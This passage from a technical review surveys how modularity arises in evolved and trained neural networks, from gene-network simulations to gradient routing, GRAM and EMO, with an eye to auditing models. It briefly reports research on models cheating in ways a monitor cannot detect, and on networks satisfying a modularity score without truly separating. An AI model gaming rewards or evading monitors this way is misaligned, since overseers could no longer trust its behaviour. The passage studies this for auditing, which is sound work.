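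The correction does not show that Clune and colleagues were wrong, because chance clustering is unlikely to separate the left and right inputs in 56% of runs or to produce units that solve each half perfectly. But it does mean researchers who penalise connections should report more than a raw Q.

### New patterns alongside old ones

Genes switch one another on and off, and the same genes have to produce different patterns of activity in different parts of the body. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) reports that modules arise when a network of genes has to gain a new pattern without losing an old one.

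Each network in the model had 10 genes, each either on or off, and started with about 20 connections. Populations of 100 networks first evolved for 500 generations to settle into pattern I. For the next 1,500 generations, selection favoured networks that could settle into pattern I from some starting states and pattern II from others. The two patterns were identical for genes 0 to 4 and opposite for genes 5 to 9.

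A connection between the two sets of genes tends to be harmful here. If gene 7 strongly influences gene 2, gene 2 is likely to switch when gene 7 does, although it should stay the same. If gene 2 strongly influences gene 7, gene 7 is likely to stay the same when it should switch. Selection therefore works against connections between the sets but preserves those within each set.

Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations and, in a longer run, stayed at its new level for at least 10,000 generations. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner also used a form of Q that adjusts for chance:

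(Q − average Q of random networks) / (highest Q of random networks − average Q of random networks)

In one example, this score rose from −0.1 to 0.7, and the best grouping separated genes 0 to 4 from genes 5 to 9. Adding a suitable pattern III raised modularity further. But when patterns I and II differed in every gene, the networks learned both without becoming more modular. This fits the explanation, because no genes had to stay the same across the two patterns.

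This mechanism doesn't depend on sparseness. In his 2018 simulations, Espinosa-Soto varied how easily networks gained connections and used a corrected score to measure how far connections concentrated within the two predicted sets. The score rose from −0.14 to 2.57 in networks with about 30 of the 100 possible connections, and from 0.07 to 1.29 in networks with about 70. The networks did not lose connections as they became modular. Density did make the task harder, because 485 of 500 populations succeeded with the fewest connections and 293 with the most.

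All these scores measure graph-structural modularity, but the match with the predicted sets is encouraging because the groups correspond to a difference in what the genes do. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner also tested whether the modules could be reused. After evolving networks to produce three patterns, they evolved them toward a fourth that combined the states of genes 0 to 4 from one old pattern with those of genes 5 to 9 from another. The networks learned this combination much faster than a random pattern, as expected if the modules were independent. However, the test compared easy and hard targets for similar networks. Comparing modular and non-modular networks that had learned the same three patterns would be stronger evidence that modularity made the difference.

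The explanation could also account for modular bacteria. A bacterium in a changing habitat has to switch between patterns of gene activity, so it needs one genotype that can produce several patterns rather than a new genotype for each environment. But it is unclear how far the result extends to other models. The host–parasite model did not become modular even when only half of its genes took part in the conflict. Among other differences, that model alternated its targets instead of requiring them together, and used continuous values instead of on and off.

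### Mutations that multiply

Wagner and colleagues saw the main open question as whether modules come from natural selection or from biases in how mutations occur. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) showed how much the form of a mutation can matter.

Most simulations mutate a connection by adding a random number to its strength. Friedlander and colleagues argue that multiplying by a random number is more realistic. Many mutations change the energy with which molecules bind, and the strength of binding depends exponentially on this energy. If the strength is e^(−E) and a mutation adds δ to E, the new strength is

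e^(−(E + δ)) = e^(−E) × e^(−δ)

so the mutation multiplies the old strength by e^(−δ).

Their simplest example has two numbers that must add up to 1. When mutations add to the numbers, the population spreads out along all the solutions, such as 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.8 and 0.2. When mutations multiply the numbers, it gathers near 1 and 0 or near 0 and 1. A typical mutation of 10% changes 0.9 by 0.09 but changes 0.001 by only 0.0001, so a number that gets close to zero tends to stay there. Multiplying by numbers around 1 also makes shrinking easier than growing, because halving a number is more likely than the doubling needed to reverse it. The result doesn't depend on this bias, since it also held under a symmetric rule that makes halving and doubling equally likely. A later *Correction* (2015) fixed the formula for that rule.

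They then evolved two layers of connections, A and B, whose combined effect AB had to match a goal. Suppose each signal must switch on its own gene and no other. Two diagonal layers, with one separate path per signal, achieve this. But so does any invertible A if B is its inverse, and almost all such pairs mix the signals' paths. The hidden and output layers of Network 2 are one example.

Populations evolved layers with many cross-connections when mutations added to connection strengths. When mutations multiplied those strengths instead, populations reached the same goal with nearly diagonal layers, in which each element connected mainly to one element in the next layer. This happened even though the goal stayed fixed and there was no penalty for connections. When the goal linked groups of signals to groups of genes, the layers separated into the same groups.

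Instead of Q, Friedlander and colleagues used a score that compares the average strength of the connections on the diagonal with that of the others. The score is 1 when only the diagonal connections remain. In this linear model, a score of 1 would guarantee that the paths are independent, because no signal could reach another signal's gene. But mutations that multiply connection strengths only bring the other connections close to zero, so the guarantee does not hold.

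The result also holds only if the goal is modular and selection is not so strict that networks cannot escape tangled solutions. Additive mutations can produce sparse networks too, if no connection may be negative. Still, this explanation is perhaps the most surprising, since modules emerge from changing only how mutations work.

### When modular networks do worse

None of this would be necessary if modular networks performed better. In *The relative efficiency of modular and non-modular networks of different size*, Tosh and McNally (2015) compared three fixed network designs and evolved only the weights. In the modular design, each group of eight inputs fed its own four hidden units, and the groups met only at the output. The other two designs were a fully connected network and a sparse network with as many connections as the modular one, placed at random. They built the graph-structural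 modularity in by hand and measured how well the networks learned to recognise a chosen set of inputs.

In small networks, with 16 inputs and 8 hidden units, the modular design did worse than the fully connected one in three of four set-ups and about equally well in the other. In large networks, with 96 inputs and 48 hidden units, the modular design did at least as well in three of the four. The fully connected network still did better in the fourth, where the units responded less sharply to their inputs.

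Some of the advantage at large sizes probably comes from having fewer connections. The large modular network had 384 connections between its inputs and hidden units, while the fully connected one had 4,608. The large sparse network came much closer to the modular one than the fully connected network did, although modular networks had a clearer advantage over sparse ones at small and intermediate sizes in a smaller set of runs that covered more sizes. The large networks had only 145 units, so these results provide little evidence about networks with billions of weights.

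In the 2016 follow-up *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, Tosh let the large networks gain and lose connections as well as change their weights. They ended with about half of the possible connections and a Q no higher than expected by chance. They also performed worse than networks with a fixed modular design, so a better solution existed, but evolving by small random steps did not reach it. Tosh varied the mutation rates, task, network size and starting connections, and never got a modular network.

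### Modules from copying

Some explanations don't require modular organisms to have any advantage. Genes often duplicate during evolution, and copying part of a network can create a second group of connected units beside the first. Later mutations can make the copies different. Modularity could also arise from the way a network grows or from random fluctuations.

Tosh tried duplicating modules to get past the obstacle that small steps could not overcome. He trained one module with eight inputs, copied it and its weights, gave the copy new inputs, and continued the evolution. Repeating this produced networks with 2, 4, 8 and 16 modules. Performance fell after each duplication, but then recovered and generally rose above its earlier level. Recovery took longer in larger networks, and in nature a rival might outcompete the organism before it recovered.

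The modules in this experiment were separate by design, so it tested whether evolution could tolerate them, not whether it would create them from a tangled network. Each duplication also added new inputs, so the extra information may explain the better performance. Copies that start out identical may also back each other up, which would make them harder to audit by ablation.

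## Training pressures that make networks modular

Developers train networks with gradient descent rather than mutation and selection, but they can still use some of the pressures from the evolutionary simulations. The easiest to copy is a penalty on connections, which a developer can add to the loss. Other methods inject noise into the network or make groups of neurons compete for inputs. None of these methods specifies in advance which part does which job, so the parts may not end up with separate jobs.

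### Penalising connections between groups

Filan and colleagues, who measured clustering with the n-cut, also tried to train networks to be more clusterable. Computing an n-cut requires a choice of groups, so they instead penalised eigenvalues of I − D⁻¹A, the matrix used in spectral clustering, which don't require one. The k-th smallest eigenvalue is 0 if the network has at least k unconnected pieces and small if it nearly does. The second-smallest is 0 for Network 1, which has two separate halves, and 1 for Network 2.

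Training penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues in small networks that classified handwritten digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

| Penalty | Pruning | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

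Without pruning, the penalty improved the n-cut without reducing accuracy. But shuffling the weights of these networks improved the n-cut further, so the gain came from the sizes of the weights, not their arrangement. With pruning, the arrangement did matter, as seven of the ten networks had a better n-cut than all 50 of their shuffled versions. The paper says little accuracy was lost, but the error rate of the pruned networks rose from 6.6% to 10.4%.

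A method that takes less compute changes only the starting weights. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, multiplied the weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and the rest by 0.6, and then trained as usual. This made plain networks more clusterable with no loss of accuracy, but it had much less effect on convolutional networks.

### Charging for distance

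In the brain, long connections cost more than short ones. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every artificial neuron a position in space and added a connection cost to the loss:

loss = task loss + λ Σ d|w|

Here w is the weight of a connection, d is its length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Even if all lengths are equal, the penalty favours Network 1, whose weights have a total size of 6, over Network 2, whose weights have a total size of about 8.5. The common L2 penalty adds up squared weights instead, which gives 6 for both networks, so it favours neither.

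Gradient descent can leave a useful neuron far from the neurons it connects to, so every 200 steps the method swaps pairs of neurons within a layer if this shortens the wiring. Each neuron keeps its connections when it moves, so the network still computes the same function.

The resulting structure is easy to see in a drawing of the network. When one output depended only on x2 and x4 and the other only on x1 and x3, training produced two separate networks. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%. The loss on one formula rose about elevenfold, but from a very low starting point.

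Modules that look separate in a diagram of a network may still depend on each other. A network that added numbers modulo 59 (keeping the remainder after division by 59) developed three visible modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, though three reliable voters could lose one and still get the right answer. The modules also depended on the starting weights. Noise of about one part in a million considerably changed the later connections, so an auditor might have to locate the modules again after every retraining.

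Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, applied the same penalty to a recurrent network of 400 hidden neurons that learned 20 tasks from neuroscience. They grouped neurons by the tasks during which their activity varied most. Neurons in the same group ended up close together, which did not happen with an ordinary L1 penalty. This would help an auditor find the groups, but the only evidence that the groups do different jobs is that they respond to different tasks, since the researchers did not remove any group.

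*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applied a connection cost to agents that learn to navigate by trial and error. Separate modules emerged for horizontal and vertical movement. Increasing the cost beyond a certain point made both sparsity and the agents' reward collapse.

In one task, some agents lost every connection to one of their actions but could still choose it. These agents pick the action with the highest score, so they take the disconnected action whenever the other scores are low enough. That action looks isolated in the wiring, although the modules behind the other actions determine when the agent takes it. A complete interface would have to include the comparison between scores.

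### Clusters in larger networks

A simpler penalty works on larger models. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divided the neurons on each side of a layer into equal groups before training and measured

C = (sum of squared weights within groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

They then trained the network to minimise its task loss minus λC. The groups were arbitrary blocks of neighbouring neurons, because starting from groups found by spectral clustering gave no lasting benefit.

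The penalty raised the score substantially. With four groups, the language model Pythia-70m rose from 0.24, about what random weights would give, to 0.97 after two passes through the data used for further training. A small transformer reached a nearly perfect score while solving its modular addition task completely.

Golechha and colleagues also found smaller circuits in the penalised network. They pruned an image classifier separately for each of its ten classes, keeping only the connections that the class needed. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average. The missing connections between groups can't explain much of this difference. They count 1,024 missing connections among 271,424 parameters. Splitting a layer of 64 by 64 neurons into four equal groups would actually remove 3,072, but that is still only about 1% of the total. The rest of the network must have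 changed too, though pruned circuits don't always match what a full network does.

Later results did not support the initial finding that the groups did different jobs. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, reported that groups specialised in particular classes, such as trucks. The revised version concluded that the modules did not bring the expected benefits for interpretability. In a version of the language model Gemma trained on chemistry questions, the groups did not specialise and the model performed worse. In GPT-2, the penalty made groups less capable on their own, and for 80% of the test samples no group could make the right prediction alone. An earlier workshop paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), had also reported benefits, but Golechha withdrew it in July 2025.

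Béna and Goodman's experiments make this less surprising, because their hand-built groups specialised only when there were almost no connections between them. The penalty encourages separation, and four groups that each do a quarter of every job can be as separate as four groups that each specialise in a different job.

### Noise that grows with activity

Biological neurons are noisy, and they are usually noisier when they are more active. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, tested whether such noise favours modular networks. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. During training, they added random noise to every activation h, with variance

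σ² |h|^α

With α = 0, the noise was the same size whatever the activation, and the networks mixed the four inputs together. The connections separated into four groups with α = 2 and with α = 1, which resembles the Poisson statistics of some real neurons. This is graph-structural modularity, because the test compared neurons by their incoming weights, but on this task the groups also matched the four functions.

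Noise upsets the cancellation that keeps x3 and x4 from affecting yA in Network 2, so changes in those inputs start to disturb yA.

This alone doesn't favour Network 1. Suppose each hidden unit's noise has a standard deviation of 10% of its activation (α = 2). On the input (3, 3, 1, 1), the noise adds variances of 0.36 to yA and 0.04 to yB in Network 1, and 0.20 to each in Network 2, so the total is 0.40 in both. Consistent with this, Qian and colleagues found that noise with α = 2 did not make linear networks modular. Poisson-like noise can make a difference even in linear networks if only one input is active at a time. If x1 is 1 and the other inputs are 0, the total variance is 41% higher in Network 2 than in Network 1.

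The effect is more general in networks with leaky rectified neurons, which shrink negative sums to a tenth of their size. The mathematics is harder for these networks, so the evidence comes mainly from experiments. In those experiments, stronger noise made the networks more modular but less accurate.

A penalty can replace the noise. For each example, it adds up

(weight out of a neuron)² × (the neuron's activation)^α

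over all connections. With α = 1 or 2, this also produced four groups, without the randomness. A plain penalty on activity separated the functions too, but it left some neurons permanently inactive. The new penalty mostly avoids this, because a neuron with weak outgoing connections pays almost nothing for being active.

The most encouraging result for locating boundaries was that the networks kept signals apart wherever the task allowed it, even when the task was not perfectly separable. When two of the four inputs had to be combined before the functions could be computed, the first layer formed three groups and the later layers formed four. When two of the outputs had to be combined, only the last layer mixed them.

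Dropout probably works similarly. Lange and colleagues found that it increased modularity greatly, while weight penalties had smaller effects. Switching off an activation h with probability p adds noise with variance of roughly ph², which is the α = 2 case. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, dropping 5% of activations was enough to produce modular connections.

The main obstacle is data, because a network can't learn that an output doesn't depend on an input without enough examples in which that input varies. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed grows roughly as D × m^D, where D is the number of separate functions and m is a constant that depends on how finely the network has to sample each input. If m were 5, four functions would take 2,500 examples and eight would take about 3 million. Their experiments also showed exponential growth. That would make it very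 hard to discover hundreds of modules at once this way, although real tasks may have structure that makes it easier.

The researchers also report in the paper's abstract that modular networks generalise far beyond their training data, but they had wired these networks into modules by hand. They trained networks to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs on two opposite quarters of a disc, then tested them on the other two quarters. Modular networks usually had almost the same error on the unseen quarters as on the training quarters, while fully connected networks did much worse on the unseen ones.

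However, two or three of the 20 modular networks learned a different function, which fitted the training half but failed on the other half. The researchers excluded the five highest and five lowest errors from their average. This describes the typical network reasonably well but leaves out the cases an auditor would worry about. All 20 networks had the same modular wiring, so an auditor could not have used it to tell which ones would fail.

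### Making modules compete

*Sparse Competitive Modules*, a method from August 2026, rewards groups of neurons for being used differently rather than for being wired separately. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided a layer of an image classifier into groups of neurons. For each image, the method keeps the most active group on and sets the others to zero.

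The network also turns the groups' activity levels into a list of shares q that add up to 1. The entropy of the list,

H(q) = −Σ q_k ln q_k

is 0 if one group has the whole share and ln K if K groups share equally. The training loss is

task loss + 0.1 × [average of H(q) over images − H(average of q over images)]

The first entropy term rewards a clear choice for each image, and the other rewards using all the groups across many images. Both are necessary, as an example with four groups shows:

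| How images use the groups | Average H(q) | H(average q) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks one group, and all groups are equally popular | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| All pick the same group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each spreads evenly over all groups | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |

Neither term uses the image's label. If dogs and vehicles go to different groups, it is because that division helps the network classify them.

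The main tests used photographs from ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, and CIFAR-100, whose photographs are smaller. Rossigneux and Haroun measured specialisation by the mutual information between an image's class and its most active group. With four groups, the mutual information can't exceed 1.39 nats.

| Training method | ImageNet-100 accuracy | Mutual information | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Mutual information |
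|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 | 47.8% | 0.11 |
| Golechha and colleagues' penalty | 57.7% | 0.05 | 49.0% | 0.14 |
| Competing modules | 57.8% | 0.65 | 48.9% | 0.49 |

On ImageNet-100, competition lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and classes from the same broad category shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. The method also worked on a small vision transformer, where accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. It most resembles a mixture of experts, in which a trained router sends each input to a few parts of the network. With 16 groups, a version with a trained router reached 51.0%, compared with 56.8% for competing modules.

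Mutual information measures how selectively a group responds, so Rossigneux and Haroun also removed each group and compared the drop in accuracy on its own classes with the drop on the others. In one layer, accuracy fell by 22.4 points on a group's own classes and 11.4 on the rest. That gap of 11.0 is barely larger than the 10.6 they found for arbitrary groups in an ordinary network. The evidence is better in the next layer, where the gap was 18.2, compared with 6.8 for arbitrary groups. These figures come from a single training run.

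### Specialists that rely on each other

For an auditor, the most informative experiment was a control that used the same two entropy terms but kept all the groups active during training. The groups still became associated with particular classes. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers then let only the chosen group run, showing that the groups still relied on one another's output. These networks also did worse under that change than competing modules did when the researchers let all the groups run.

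Gradient descent explains this fairly well. If one group makes an error that another group cancels, the final answer is right, so training changes neither group much. When only one group runs, nothing else in the layer can correct its errors, so training has to fix them within that group. In the bill-paying agent, a checker trained alongside a planner could learn to recognise forged signatures but never learn to reject unsigned bills, because the planner always filters those out. The checker would look like a specialist in approvals, but an auditor would be wrong to assume it could handle every bill.

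Groups trained to work alone perform worse together. Switching on all the groups lowered the accuracy of the competing modules from 58.1% to 53.5%, and from 59.4% to 36.2% when two layers had competing groups. Each group's performance therefore depends on the other groups being switched off. This is a suitable assumption for a contract, because the program that runs the network enforces it on every input and an auditor can read the relevant code.

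The groups are still not fully independent, because they share the earlier layers and the final classifier. The choice of group also depends on every group's activity, so retraining one group to respond more strongly could take images away from another group whose weights had not changed. After any update, an auditor would have to recheck which inputs each group receives.

### Switching goals

The best-known results on switching between goals with shared subgoals come from evolutionary simulations. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) reviews them and reports that random goal changes did not produce modularity, and that modularity declined once the goals stopped changing. If the same decline occurs under gradient descent, a long final stage of training on one fixed goal could undo the modularity gained from switching.

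The small example with four numbers suggests that gradient descent can sometimes follow the same path as evolution. The starting values a = b = 0.5 meet the first goal, a + b = 1. Gradient descent on the second goal, a − b = 1, then raises a and lowers b by equal amounts, so their sum stays at 1 and they end at a = 1 and b = 0. But training on both goals at once would give the same answer, so the example gives no reason to switch between them. When no single network can meet both goals, evolution favours modular networks because they adapt faster after each switch. Ordinary gradient descent has no direct equivalent, because it doesn't select among competing networks.

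### When a modularity score becomes the target

A modularity score may be much less informative about networks trained to score well than about ordinary networks. Filan and colleagues' unpruned networks are a mild example, since the penalty improved their n-cut but shuffled versions did even better. This can happen without anyone trying to cheat, because gradient descent lowers a penalty in whatever way harms task performance least, which need not be the way the developer intended.

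Golechha and colleagues' score squares the connection weights, which understates the combined effect of many weak connections, so groups can influence each other more than a score of 0.97 suggests. With four groups, three quarters of the possible connections run between groups. If these hold 3% of the total squared weight, a typical one is still about 10% as strong as a connection within a group. There are three times as many of them, so if their signals all point the same way, together they can deliver about 30% as much signal as the connections within groups.

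A network can also mix signals in layers the score doesn't cover. If Network 2 had an extra layer that only copied g1 and g2, that layer would get a perfect score of 1 when g1 and its copy formed one group and g2 and its copy formed the other. Both groups would still carry mixtures of h1 and h2, because the layer before mixes them and the layer after unmixes them. The same could happen in a transformer if the penalty covers only the layers of ordinary neurons, as in Golechha and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2. Groups that are separate inside such a layer can still exchange information through the residual stream.

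Having fewer connections between groups does not guarantee that less information passes between them. Suppose one group sends another two whole numbers from 0 to 99, a and b, over two connections. It could instead send 100a + b over one connection, and the other group could recover both numbers. The wiring would look more modular, but the groups would depend on each other as much as before. A trained network may not learn such a neat code, but it can learn to send more information through each connection, and a penalty on the number or strength of connections encourages this.

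Noise makes it harder to send both a and b over a single connection. If the noise on that connection has a standard deviation of 10, the receiving group can usually recover a approximately but loses most of b. If the noise has a fixed size, the network could compensate by making the signal larger. This doesn't help if the noise grows in proportion to the signal, as with α = 2. Poisson-like noise is in between, because a signal 100 times as large has only 10 times as much noise. This is a reason to prefer noise over a wiring penalty, although no experiment described here measured how much information still crossed between groups.

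Golechha and colleagues' results don't show whether their networks were exploiting the score in any of these ways. Groups that each did a little of everything would explain the lack of specialisation equally well. An auditor could learn more by deleting all the remaining connections between groups and running the network again. If accuracy collapses, the network relied on the last 3%. If accuracy barely changes, the developer could release the version without those connections, and the auditor could then confirm from the weights that nothing crosses between the groups in that layer. That guarantee would cover the whole network only if the groups were separate in every other layer too.

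## Assigning knowledge to chosen parts during training

Penalties, noise and competition all leave gradient descent to determine what each group of neurons does. Developers who know what their training examples are about can assign those functions themselves by controlling which examples update which parameters. Each part then has a known location and an intended function, and developers can delete it to see whether the corresponding ability disappears.

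### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the general method. The network runs on every example as usual, but before the weights change, the method multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. A part of the network learns normally if its mask is 1 and learns nothing from that example if its mask is 0.

In a simple example, two weights, a and b, multiply the same signal x, and the output is (a + b)x. The weight a is in the core of the network, and b is in a part that the developer wants to be able to remove. For every virology text, x and the correct output are both 1, so the loss is (1 − a − b)² and the gradient for each weight is −2(1 − a − b). Both weights start at 0, and the step size is 0.1.

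In ordinary training, the first step raises both weights to 0.2, and they eventually settle at 0.5 each. Deleting b then leaves an output of 0.5, so half of what the network learned about virology remains. If a has a mask of 0 on virology texts, training on them changes only b, which rises to 0.2 in the first step and eventually to 1. Deleting b then reduces the output to 0.

Cloud and colleagues' most direct test used a network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then redraws it. They let training on the digits 0 to 4 shape only the first 16 numbers, and training on 5 to 9 shape only the other 16. They then trained a separate decoder on each half. The decoder for the second half could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The separation could have failed, because a network trained on one set of digits normally encodes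 the other set quite well too. Training a decoder on a part is also better evidence of what the part contains than removing it, because the decoder tests for the information directly, although a stronger decoder might have found more.

### What happens to examples without labels

Labels are never complete, so a network trained on data with every text labelled as virology filtered out still learns virology from the texts that the labels missed. Gradient routing may do better than filtering because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once a part of the network has learned a topic from labelled examples, it also helps to predict unlabelled examples of that topic, which leaves smaller errors for the rest of the network to learn from.

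Suppose half of the virology texts are unlabelled and update both weights, a and b, while the labelled half updates only b. If the two kinds of text alternate and the steps are small, b learns twice as fast as a.

| Training | a | b | Output without b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Routing, all texts labelled | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Routing, half the texts labelled | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
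| Filtering out the labelled half, with no b | 1 | – | 1 |

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured absorption in language models. Their version of gradient routing, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), treats three kinds of data differently:

| Training text | Removable part | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic to remove | On | The removable part only |
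| Unlabelled | On | The whole network |
| Labelled as other material | Off | The rest of the network only |

Switching the part off for some of the other material teaches the network to work without it.

In one test, a model with 64 million parameters learned from children's stories in English and Spanish. The removable part assigned to Spanish consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer. When 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label, the model without this part predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. Shilov and colleagues divide the second token count by the first and call the result leakage, which here is 0.965/144 ≈ 0.007. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 1. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled,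 and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

So the unlabelled Spanish taught the rest of the network very little, but the reason is less clear. Unlabelled Spanish text produced larger gradients, relative to the size of the weights, in the Spanish part than elsewhere, as absorption predicts. But the rest of the network received gradients of similar size from Spanish and English. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports no strong separation in its own exploratory experiments and describes its evidence for absorption as weak.

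The Spanish labels were also missing at random, whereas real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text, and a dishonest developer would choose what to leave unlabelled. Ward and colleagues tested a harder case, in which a monitor could never detect some kinds of cheating. Deleting the removable part often removed the undetected kinds too, but they warn that this can fail if the part learns something too specific to the kinds the monitor catches.

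In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, using labels from an existing classifier. Restoring that knowledge took 350 steps of retraining on biology, the same as for a model trained without articles on biology or related subjects. A model that had learned biology and then had it suppressed needed 50 steps. The method required about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same performance on general topics.

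### Several removable modules in one model

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several topics at once. They wanted to let a developer give advanced virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else, without training two models. The company AE Studio did this work with Anthropic and released it in July 2026.

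Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of neurons for each sensitive topic to every layer of ordinary neurons. If h is the layer's input, its output is

core(h) + Σ s_i × module_i(h)

where s_i is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. Everything else in the network, including the attention layers, belongs to the core. In the main experiment, training followed two rules:

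- On a batch of text about a sensitive topic, the core and that topic's module both run. The module always learns, and the core learns from half of these batches.
- On a batch of general text, the core runs and learns. In a fifth of these batches, a randomly chosen module also runs and learns, which gets the core used to having modules on.

Roland and colleagues found that letting the core learn from sensitive text improves the model's predictions on a topic when its module is on, but also leaves the model better at predicting that topic after the module is removed. They report results as compute ratios, where 0.7 means that a model predicts some kind of text as well as an ordinary model did after 70% of its training. In small models of children's stories, a core that never learned from the special topics gave ratios of 0.69 on removed topics and 0.88 on topics whose module was on. A core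 that always learned from them gave 0.89 and 1.04.

The story models had 26 million parameters, and 4 of the 48 story topics were removable. The table compares GRAM with three alternatives. Filtering trains a separate model for each combination of topics. LoRA trains a model on general text and then adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each topic. MaxEnt is meant to erase topics from a finished model.

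| Method | General text | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratio of 0.77 on removed topics is about the same as the score of filtered models, which never saw those topics, so it doesn't mean the removal failed. A model can learn most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens from other stories. Given an opening about a strange whirring sound, the GRAM model continued with a small alien when its alien module was on and with tiny robots when the module was off.

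A larger experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four real subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and Lisp code, which stood in for specialised code. The training data had about 40 million tokens on each subject and 16 billion tokens of general text. GRAM and LoRA both came close to matching filtering, which needed a separate training run for each of five models.

GRAM combined topics better than LoRA. With all four modules on, the model predicted virology text about as well as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all the modules on. LoRA did worse on every kind of text when all its adapters were active. Because each of GRAM's four modules can be on or off, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations, although the main results cover only six: no modules, each module alone, and all four.

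Roland and colleagues then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, their performance on removed topics fell further behind that of an ordinary model of the same size. The researchers did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on the kept topic was unexpectedly high, probably because they had changed how they accumulated gradients without adjusting another setting to match.

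Roland and colleagues note in their own summary of the paper that these scores are relative, and that in absolute terms the bigger models are still better at the removed topics than the smaller ones. A widening gap therefore doesn't give an auditor the absolute limit needed to establish that a model can't help someone make a dangerous virus.

The half-labelled test is the most interesting result for anyone who doubts the labels. Roland and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and hid the labels of half its training data. GRAM ran and updated every part on the unlabelled text, while filtering and LoRA treated it as general text. The compute ratio on removed topics was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, 0.96 compared with 0.99. This result required much smaller modules than before, and the missing labels were again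 random.

All of this concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Instruction-tuning a GRAM model, so that it follows requests, is still an open problem and could weaken the separation. Roland and colleagues call the research preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied it to production models. Ward and colleagues have since used gradient routing after pretraining, on models with up to 32 billion parameters. But they added new removable neurons to a frozen model, so their results don't show whether modules created during pretraining would survive later training.

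### Letting documents choose the experts

Many large language models are already mixtures of experts, in which each layer of ordinary neurons becomes a collection of smaller networks, called experts, and a router. For each token x, the router gives expert i a share p_i, and only the few experts with the largest shares run:

output = Σ p_i × expert_i(x)

Mixture-of-experts designs save computation, but the experts rarely correspond to subjects. They tend to specialise in kinds of words, such as prepositions or names, so a single page of mathematics uses most of them.

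Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, changed this without using any topic labels. Their method, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and Berkeley, relies on the fact that the tokens in one document are usually about the same subject. During training it works like this:

1. Average the router's shares over all the tokens in a document.
2. Put the d experts with the highest averages into a pool.
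3. Let each token choose its experts only from this pool.

If four experts have average shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and d is 2, every token must use the first two, even a token that would otherwise have gone to the fourth. The method picks d at random for each document, so that the model learns to work with pools of different sizes.

Training a mixture of experts normally also rewards it for using all the experts equally. If the reward is calculated over only a few documents at a time, it pushes the tokens of each document towards different experts, which is the opposite of what EMO needs. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated it over many more documents, so that the use of experts could even out across documents.

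Their model has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for any token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one that is always on. They compared it with a standard mixture of the same size, trained on the same trillion tokens:

| Test of the full model | EMO | Standard mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.1 | 63.9 |
| Five tests with written answers | 57.9 | 59.7 |
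| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.8 | 42.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 18.5 | 19.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 12.0 | 13.9 |
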